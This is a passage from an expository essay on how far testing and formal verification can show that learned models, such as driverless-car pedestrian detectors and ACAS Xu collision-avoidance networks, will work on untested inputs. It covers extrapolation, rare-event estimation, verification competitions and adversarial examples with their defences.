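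With one or two inputs, engineers can cover a range by testing at regular intervals, as long as they know that the output changes little between neighbouring tests. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten steps along each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations, but 20 inputs make 10²⁰, which would take about three million years to test at a million a second. A picture with 150,528 colour values has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ combinations even if each value can only be dark or light, which is far too many to test. A million training pictures could cover the combinations of only about 20 of those values.

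This count exaggerates the difficulty, since real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. But even if they varied in only 20 ways, a grid with ten steps along each would need 10²⁰ photographs, and nobody has a list of the ways in which photographs vary.

### Test pictures outside the convex hull

If new inputs mostly fell between the training examples, the model would only have to fill gaps. "Between" can be defined precisely using the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Researchers often call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and many expect a model to do worse when it extrapolates.

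Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds

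2^(d/2) / d

The number of training points needed is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions, and for a 224 by 224 colour picture it has more than 22,000 digits. Real pictures do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested collections of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and larger photographs (ImageNet). They cropped the pictures to a small central patch or shrank them, then measured the share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures. That share dropped exponentially as they kept more colour values, and was negligible well before they reached the full picture.

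Test pictures also fall outside the hull of the training pictures more often as more of the features that a trained network computes from each picture are used. With ten randomly chosen features, 90 per cent of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of about a million training pictures. The share was 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. Having data that vary in only a few ways does not help. Even when the points lay along a single curve winding through space, the number of training points needed to keep new points likely to fall inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

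An input outside the convex hull of the training points is not necessarily new to the model. If all the training points lie on a circle, their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so any other point on the circle falls outside it, however many training points there are. With a million of them, though, the new point has very close neighbours. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains more generally that in high dimensions nearly all the volume of an object lies close to its boundary, so even a fresh sample from the training distribution tends to fall outside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than examples.

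Image classifiers do very well on test pictures that are almost all outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues reject the hull as a guide to performance rather than conclude that the models are unreliable. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), which found every CIFAR-10 test picture outside the hull, suggests that a network's boundaries between classes inside the hull extend beyond it and still work there.

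Because of this result, testing inside an envelope cannot be defended by claiming that later pictures will lie between the tested ones in this geometric sense. But the hull does not show which later pictures are novel inputs, because it does not depend on the rule that the network learned.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Engineers can learn more by counting kinds of event. Suppose that a test fleet has recorded a million events on the road and that people have sorted them into kinds, such as a cyclist running a red light or a mattress in the lane. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed out of wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the record:

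probability of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

N₁/n estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, where n is the number of events in the record and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. This works because an event removed from the record at random can stand in for the next one. The rest of the record contains no other event of its kind if that kind occurred only once, which is true of N₁ of the n events.

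If 2,000 kinds occur once in the first million events, the chance that the next event belongs to a new kind is 0.2 per cent. About 20,000 of the next 10 million events should belong to kinds missing from the first million. Some of these kinds will recur, so there will be fewer than 20,000 of them. The rate of new kinds will fall if engineers add each one to the training data as it turns up.

The estimate can also be reassuring. If only three kinds had occurred once, unseen kinds would make up about three events in a million. This is a useful prediction about untested inputs, drawn from ordinary records, and the strong form of the claim rules out such predictions. However, the quality of the prediction depends on how events are sorted into kinds. If people split "scooter" into "scooter with one rider" and "scooter with two riders at night", more kinds will occur once and the estimate will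 rise. For a learned model, the relevant sorting depends on the model's own rule, which engineers usually cannot read. The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same source as the record, so it fails when a fleet moves to a new city. A model may well handle a new kind of event correctly.

### Heavy tails

The same number of past surprises can be followed by very different numbers of future ones. In this invented example, engineers successfully fix each kind of surprise the first time the fleet meets it.

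| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 50,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 50,000 miles | 250 million miles |
| Rate of surprises at the start | 1 in 5,000 miles | 1 in 5,000 miles |
| Miles needed to cut the rate tenfold | About 115,000 | About 576 million |

After a million miles, fleet B has met about 200 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing them has removed only 0.4 per cent of the problem. Its engineers could have predicted this with the Good-Turing estimate, because almost every kind of surprise in the log had occurred only once. Before any fixes, a log of 200 surprises from fleet A would contain only ten kinds, each occurring about 20 times.

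Phil Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). A distribution has a heavy tail if rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total, as in fleet B. Koopman warned that with such a distribution, simply driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. The vehicle would have to detect and handle surprises that nobody had prepared it for.

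Squair (2018) pointed out in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, that the problem becomes more visible as a fleet grows. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would meet one of fleet B's kinds of surprise about once in 50 years. With 10,000 cars, the fleet would meet it twice a year.

Koopman's conclusion depends on whether real surprises have a heavy tail. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, treat the long tail as a critical bottleneck. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a power law, in which frequency falls off slowly towards the extremes, fits the variation in how both people and automated vehicles drive, especially among rare behaviours. This supports Koopman's premise, but it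 also makes the tail easier to deal with. Because the law has only one or two parameters, engineers might use more common manoeuvres to estimate how often extreme ones occur, though they could not use it to predict the arrival of a new kind of vehicle.

Koopman has since argued in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that remote assistance, in which staff help a car from a distance, is the "unlikely hero" for such cases. But he thinks the industry needs to take seriously how well remote assistance works.

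### What a generalization bound promises

Learning theory offers a guarantee that does not depend on sorting events into kinds. Suppose that engineers test a finished model on n held-out examples, each drawn independently from the distribution the model will meet in use. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the accepted risk that the sample was misleading. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. A detector with a measured error rate of 0.2 per cent therefore has a true rate of at most about 1.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A million examples would shrink the extra term to about 0.1 per cent.

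Engineers can't use this formula on the training examples, because training selected the model for doing well on them. The simplest correction adds ln M to ln(1/δ), where M is the number of models that training could have produced. For a small network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, ln M is about 288,000, and the formula's margin falls below 1 per cent only with about 1.4 billion examples. Theorists have proved tighter bounds, but for large networks held-out data usually gives a more useful figure.

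Either way, the guarantee concerns an average over one distribution. It bounds the sum that Pai uses to define the probability of failure, so a regulator who sets a numerical target can use it as evidence, but it gives no assurance about any particular input. The detector that missed every wheelchair user is well within its bound, and the bound no longer applies once wheelchair users become more common than they were in the test.

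Showing that an error rate is very low also takes a very long test, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave. This is why it takes so many miles to show that a vehicle rarely crashes.

### Checking a network on every input

To get a guarantee for each input, engineers have to analyse the network's arithmetic instead of sampling its answers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for prototype networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together took up less than 3 megabytes.

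Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot rule out a wrong answer in an encounter that was not simulated.

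Each network has 300 nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so it has two possible states. If engineers knew the state of every node, the network would reduce to a linear formula that they could search completely with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

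Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids trying every combination of the nodes' cases. It lets nodes temporarily break the rule that a node outputs its sum if positive and zero otherwise, then repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into a node's two cases only after repairing that node five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

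Reluplex checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those nobody tested. The table gives five of the ten properties. The shares of the input box (the full range of all five inputs) are calculated from the ranges that Katz and colleagues list.

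| Property | Share of the input box | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | 1 in 5,000 | Proven for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 3. With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 1 in 40 million | Proven for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 in 2,000 | Proven for the one network tested | 50 hours |
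| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | All of it | Timed out on the one network tested | No result |
| 8. With large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 in 900 | Counterexample for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice for a distant and much slower intruder, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advice, and decided that the property had been too strict.

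In 2017, the proofs covered small parts of the box, and the one attempt on all of it failed. Verification programs have improved greatly since. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and thirteen programs in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the thirteen decided all 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, including property 7, within a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, often took about two seconds per check, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

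Another set of checks in the competition covers every state of a control system with two to six variables. Each network combines the controller, a model of how the system moves, and a safety certificate that marks certain states as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three programs decided all 12 cases, proving six and disproving six.

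These six proofs show that the strong form of the claim is not true of all learned models. Where such a proof exists, engineers can rely on more than tests and the hope that similar inputs within the declared box get similar answers. They may even have better assurance than they would from reading and testing hand-written code, since a reader can overlook a case.

A proof about a control system holds for the modelled motion, which may differ from the real motion. The ACAS Xu properties describe individual pieces of advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. A proof over the whole box would also not have exposed the missing air temperature in the takeoff example, because temperature was not one of the inputs.

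Verifiers can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its results were strictly guaranteed. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues reported on a competition between verifiers, counting 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from one established program, 58 from another and one from the winner. The runner-up's developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

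### Why "contains a pedestrian" is not yet a checkable property

Some properties can be proved even for large networks. In 2026 the competition's winning program proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. But these properties, like most of the competition's checks on image networks, concern small changes to given pictures. A typical check is whether a network's answer stays the same however the colour values in one labelled photograph change, as long as each changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

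For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, such a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits and more than any test programme could check. But the number of possible pictures of that size has 7,399 digits, and the ones covered all look almost identical to the original, so the next photograph from the road will not be among them.

Even these local proofs often fail. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that researchers had trained to make proofs easier. The best of them on small photographs classified 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly, and a proof that the answer stays the same under changes of up to 2/255 succeeded for 66.0 per cent. A wider version classified 85.4 per cent correctly, and the proof succeeded for 60.3 per cent. For three networks that read German traffic signs, the winning program found violations in 36 of 45 checks and proved none.

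The main obstacle is that somebody has to state the property in terms of the inputs, and faster verifiers would not help with that. For ACAS Xu this is easy, because "straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges of distance, angle and speed, and the lookup table gives the right advice. For a pedestrian detector, the property would be "if the picture contains a pedestrian, the network reports one". Checking it would require a formula that picks out, from all possible pictures, those that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Checks around labelled photographs avoid the problem by using a person's label for one picture and assuming that it also holds for nearly identical pictures.

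Some researchers use a second network to supply the missing definition. One set of checks in the 2026 competition joins a picture generator to a network that estimates distance. The generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a matching camera picture. This reduces the input to five numbers, as in ACAS Xu, and a verifier can check whether the estimated distance agrees with the requested one over a range of scenes. The two best programs decided 20 of the 21 cases, proving eight and finding violations in 12. The proofs apply only to pictures the generator can produce, and assume that each picture shows what its five numbers describe. If a pedestrian generator built the same way never drew anyone in a wheelchair, a proof based on it would not cover wheelchair users.

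## Experiments that search for inputs the model gets wrong

Researchers can search for pictures on which a pedestrian detector fails, though nobody can yet prove that a detector works on every picture its operating envelope permits. Such a search can show that failures exist but not how often they occur, because Pai's formula for the probability of failure also includes the chance that a system in use will meet each input.

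Some researchers alter a picture until the network gets it wrong. Others collect unaltered photographs and keep only the ones that a network gets wrong.

### Pictures altered by a search

A network that recognizes a photograph ought to recognize a nearly identical copy of it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that it often does not. They took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it by having an optimization program minimize

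c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term grows with the size of the change, the second measures how far the network is from outputting l, and c sets the balance between them. The program also had to keep every colour value within its normal range.

Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every picture they tried, for every network they studied. For AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. People could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers named such pictures adversarial examples.

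An altered photograph of a street shows the same street in the same light and weather, so it meets every declared condition that the original met. In the speed limiter, engineers could rely on one test for a whole class of readings because the code sent every reading in the class down the same branch. Adversarial examples show that a model can get one picture right and another in the same class wrong, even when the class is so narrow that people cannot tell the pictures apart.

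Random changes cause far fewer errors than changes found by search. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, but 51 per cent of the answers were still right. The changes found by search had a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the network they targeted got every digit wrong.

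They also tested whether the weakness was specific to one network. They split 60,000 training digits into halves, trained a network on each half, and altered test digits until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network got 5.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent after random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network got 43 per cent wrong, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise. Networks trained on different data therefore share some weaknesses, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared mistakes. A developer who adds a second network as a backup cannot assume that the two will fail independently.

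The result was puzzling because the same networks did well on held-out pictures. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every picture, just as there is a rational number close to every real number. They said they did not deeply understand how often such pictures appear.

### The fast gradient sign method

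Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper search. During training, a program works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. The same calculation can treat the parameters as fixed and work out the effect of each input value instead. The fast gradient sign method then moves every input value by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the error:

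η = ε × sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y) )

∇ₓ L lists the effect of each input value on L, and sign turns each effect into +1 or −1. The result is the change η, and the altered picture is x + η. Computing η takes one pass through the network, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' optimization needs many.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so crude a method works by looking at the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

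score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that it answers "pedestrian" if the score is above zero. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, makes every term push the score the same way. The score rises by

ε × ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| ) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. The change to any one input stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the change to the score grows with n.

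For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose that the average weight is 0.01, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest change an image file can record. The score then moves by

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If ordinary pictures score within a few points of zero, this shift reverses most of the answers. A classifier with the same average weight for digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels has only 784 inputs, so its score would move by 0.03. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the number of inputs, because training tends to make weights smaller when there are more of them.

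Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input goes up or down by ε at random, and the weights are all about equally large, the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 0.015 in the picture example. The searched change moves it √n times as far, which is 388 times in this example, regardless of how large the weights are. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' noise had so little effect.

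Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that tells handwritten threes from sevens. Setting ε to 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. That is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits because they are almost entirely black and white. A deeper network, reading all ten digits, got 89.4 per cent of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. For one photograph, changes of 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier.

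The linear arithmetic does not depend on training. A programmer who chose 150,528 weights by hand would produce a classifier with the same weakness, so the arithmetic alone does not support the weak form of the claim. However, programmers rarely write formulas of that kind. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that deep networks, unlike linear classifiers, can represent functions that resist such changes, but that ordinary training does not require them to learn one.

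### Competing explanations

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". In networks of the kind that Reluplex checks, the output is a linear formula of the inputs only within a region where no node switches between its two cases. If the explanation were exactly right, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same linear region. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a network's behaviour is less linear in the direction the fast method chooses than in a random direction. The fast method still finds failures, so the explanation is a useful approximation, but it does not fully account for them.

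In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the cause lies in the data. They suggested that pictures contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see and small changes can destroy.

Their experiment started with an ordinary collection of labelled pictures. For each picture, they chose a new label and searched for a small change that made an ordinary network give that label. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog so that the network classified it as a cat, though people still saw a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with their new labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. In one version they chose the new labels at random, so only the non-robust features could predict them, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not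 Created Equal* (2026) explains.

Most labels in that collection look wrong to a person, and a network that used only what people see would have learned nothing useful from it. The fresh network still did well on ordinary pictures, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, making a collection that kept only the features that survive small changes. Ordinary training on this second collection produced a network with good resistance to attack.

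If this is right, an operating envelope cannot describe the patterns the network depends on, because the people who write the envelope cannot see them. Most shortcuts are different, since people can usually recognize them once somebody points them out.

Other papers interpret the result differently. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, because if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features. It calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights.

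The dispute affects which remedy an engineer should choose. If the errors come from a pattern in the data, a new network trained on the same data will probably make them too. If they come from blind spots in one network's weights, retraining will probably move the blind spots, and a vote among several networks could catch the errors. Szegedy and colleagues' results on digits fit a mixture of the two. Most of the smallest changes that fooled one network did not fool the network trained on the other half of the data, but many of the enlarged changes did. The theory is still unsettled, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes earlier work only as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

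### Whether it matters on roads without attackers

Adversarial examples may matter for a car's safety even though few people on the road are trying to fool its cameras, and rain and low sun are not chosen to cause errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) connects these examples to random noise, which cameras do meet.

The linear classifier shows the connection. Let d be the distance from a picture to the nearest picture that the classifier gets wrong, and let σ be the standard deviation of the random noise in each colour value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the error matters, so

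error rate in noise = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that the noise is heavy, with σ = 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, and that the classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies of a picture wrong. Then d is 2.33 × 0.1, or 0.233. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, noise of this strength moves the picture a distance of about 38.8, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. With weights of equal size, a search could reach it by changing about 15 per cent of the colour values by one brightness step each.

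An error rate of 1 per cent in heavy noise thus goes together with an adversarial example whose changes are too small to see. An engineer who finds such an example can then test the classifier in heavy noise, where it may also fail. To see how widespread these failures were, Ford and colleagues added random noise to each test picture in a collection of small photographs. Even networks trained on noisy pictures made many errors on noisy versions of most of the test pictures, so the errors were not limited to a few difficult pictures.

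The same formula also supports the sceptical engineer's view. If the noise is a fifth as strong, with σ = 0.02, the same d of 0.233 gives an error rate of about 1 in 10³¹. In practice, random noise will then never cause an error, although the adversarial example is just as close as before. Engineers can therefore estimate a failure rate from the distance to the nearest error only if they also know the strength of the noise, which they have to measure in the field. The formula also assumes that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, which is only approximately true of real networks.

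Image classifiers score much higher on ordinary disturbances than on searched ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, also ranks networks on small photographs degraded by a program with common corruptions such as noise and blur. In its August 2025 list, the top network correctly classified 92.78 per cent of the degraded photographs and 96.56 per cent of the originals. No network comes close to 92.78 per cent when a search chooses the changes.

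### Defences and their scores

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the defence that became standard, adversarial training. At each step of training, the program attacks the current network and trains it on the altered pictures along with the originals, by minimizing

½ × L(f(x; θ), y) + ½ × L(f(x + η; θ), y)

Adversarial training alters the training inputs to make the network fail, and recomputes the alterations at every step because the network keeps changing. It cut one digit network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise. The adversarially trained network was still confident when it misclassified altered digits, at 81.4 per cent on average.

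Their test used the attack they had trained against. Other researchers published defences that resisted a weak attack but failed against a stronger one, so RobustBench runs the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every network. An answer counts as correct only if none of the attacks changes it. In April 2026, four published defences on RobustBench's main list scored below 2 per cent.

The perturbation size is the most an attack may change any one colour value. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), CIFAR-100 (small photographs of a hundred kinds) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The CIFAR figures come from the April 2026 lists, and the ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's (2026) survey of the leaderboard's networks.

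| Network | Perturbation size | Correct, unaltered pictures | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, entry with proofs | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proven) |
| CIFAR-100, best entry | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best entry | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

For one in five CIFAR-10 test pictures, the best network classifies the original correctly but gets it wrong after an attack changes it by 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range from dark to light.

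The scores under attack are upper limits, because a better search may find failures that AutoAttack missed. The second entry on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28 per cent until a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10. The best ImageNet entry uses the same defensive technique, and its score of 62.12 per cent comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may also be too high.

Only a proof can rule out better attacks. Researchers call the distance within which no change can alter the answer a certified radius. Szegedy and colleagues had already described one way to obtain it. If L is a number such that the network's outputs never move more than L times as far as its input, and the winning score leads the next by a margin g, then no change smaller than

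g / (√2 × L)

can alter the answer. An upper limit for L follows from multiplying the limits for the separate layers. The limits that Szegedy and colleagues give for eight layers of AlexNet multiply to about 790,000. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 0.000009, but the smallest change that an image file can record, one step in one colour value, has a size of 0.004. The guarantee would cover the original picture and nothing else. As Szegedy and colleagues emphasize, a large limit does not mean that adversarial examples exist, and a small one would guarantee that none do.

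Developers can train networks to have tighter limits, but this makes the networks less accurate. The CIFAR-10 entry with proofs is a small five-layer network that classifies fewer than half of the unaltered pictures correctly. Attacks reduce its score to 32.64 per cent and the proofs cover 32.24 per cent, so its accuracy under attack is known to within 0.4 percentage points. That is too low for use in a car. The specially trained networks in the 2026 verification competition did much better, but they had to resist changes of only 2/255.

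Larger networks and more data have closed part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04 per cent under attack. The network now at the top of the leaderboard, from 2024, scores almost 30 points more and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a gain of 11.4 points over the previous ImageNet record from training a very large network on a web-scale dataset. Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard from after 2024.

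Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary networks. Where accuracy was available for an ordinary network of the same design, the robust networks scored 4.0 to 14.0 points lower on average, depending on the collection of pictures and the type of attack. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 gets 99.5 per cent right, almost six points more than the leading robust one. If a driverless car's detector lost that much accuracy, the loss would apply to every picture it received, while the resistance to attack would help only with altered pictures. This is probably a bad trade for a developer who worries more about rain and unusual pedestrians than about attackers. A network that scores higher under attack can therefore fail more often in use.

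### Photographs selected because a network fails on them

A search can use unaltered inputs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected real photographs that people find easy and networks get wrong. Their collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They chose the classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, such as taking one breed of terrier for another.

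They began by downloading photographs of these classes that users of public websites, such as the nature site iNaturalist, had already labelled. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, then examined ten different crops of each photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right, or if either gave the correct class a confidence above 15 per cent. To keep the errors varied, they also allowed each particular confusion to appear at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorized the classes then picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them. For dragonflies, the numbers fell as follows:

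| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Wrong in every crop, with low confidence in "dragonfly" | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Selected by hand | 80 |

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90 per cent of the usual ImageNet pictures in these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17 per cent right, while the students got about 90 per cent by the paper's estimate. The larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1 per cent, and DeiT-base, a network with a quite different design, scored 28.2 per cent.

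Networks relied on background shortcuts in the photographs, associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with a species of monkey. They identified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. No ordinary envelope would exclude a hummingbird feeder or a swimming alligator, so these failures are the kind expected from the envelope argument, and they occurred without an attacker.

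The remedies available at the time achieved little. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A to 1.68 per cent, so resistance to tiny changes did not carry over to unusual photographs. Pre-training on about 14 million photographs raised the score to 11.41 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80 per cent of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where it still scored below 2 per cent. This result bears on Koopman's doubt about driving, failing and fixing, because training on several thousand collected failures did not enable the network to handle new ones.

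Selecting test inputs that one model gets wrong biases comparisons between models. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10 of every 100 photographs, with 5 of those errors in common. The first classifier scores zero on the photographs it misclassifies, while the second scores 50 per cent on them. Selecting the photographs that the second misclassifies reverses the scores. A score on ImageNet-A therefore depends partly on how good a network is and partly on how little it resembles ResNet-50, so some of DeiT-base's lead over ResNet-152 may come from its different design.

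The bias explains only part of the result. DeiT-base got 72 per cent of the photographs wrong. If its errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, filtering against ResNet-50 would hardly have affected its score, and it would have got most of them right. Hendrycks and colleagues are right to conclude that the networks shared weaknesses, as Szegedy and colleagues had found for altered digits.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures have since scored far higher on ImageNet-A, so larger models have closed much of this gap too. How much remains is hard to judge from ImageNet-A, because its photographs come from public websites and a model trained on web pictures may have seen some of them with their captions. They are also photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, and the ones a current model finds difficult may be quite different.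 To find those, researchers would have to run the current model on a large set of new photographs and keep the ones it gets wrong.

A failure rate depends on the discarded photographs as much as the selected ones. A ResNet-50's score of 2.17 per cent on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't estimate how often the model fails, because Hendrycks and colleagues discarded almost every photograph it could classify correctly. Their dragonfly counts do give a rate, since 8,925 of the 81,413 photographs downloaded, or about 11 per cent, got past the filter. But this rate covers only photographs that iNaturalist users chose to upload, and it includes any with a wrong label or a dragonfly too small to see. The finished collection contains 80 photographs, about one in a thousand of those downloaded, but that fraction depends on how long the students worked, since they could have selected hundreds more.

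## Experiments on models that learn the wrong cue

The hummingbird feeders and snow shovels in ImageNet-A suggest that one reason models fail on ordinary scenes is that they have learned a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. But Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that networks got wrong, so their collection doesn't show how a network comes to depend on such a cue. Other researchers have looked at how often the cue and the right answer occur together in training, and then measured how a model does when they don't.

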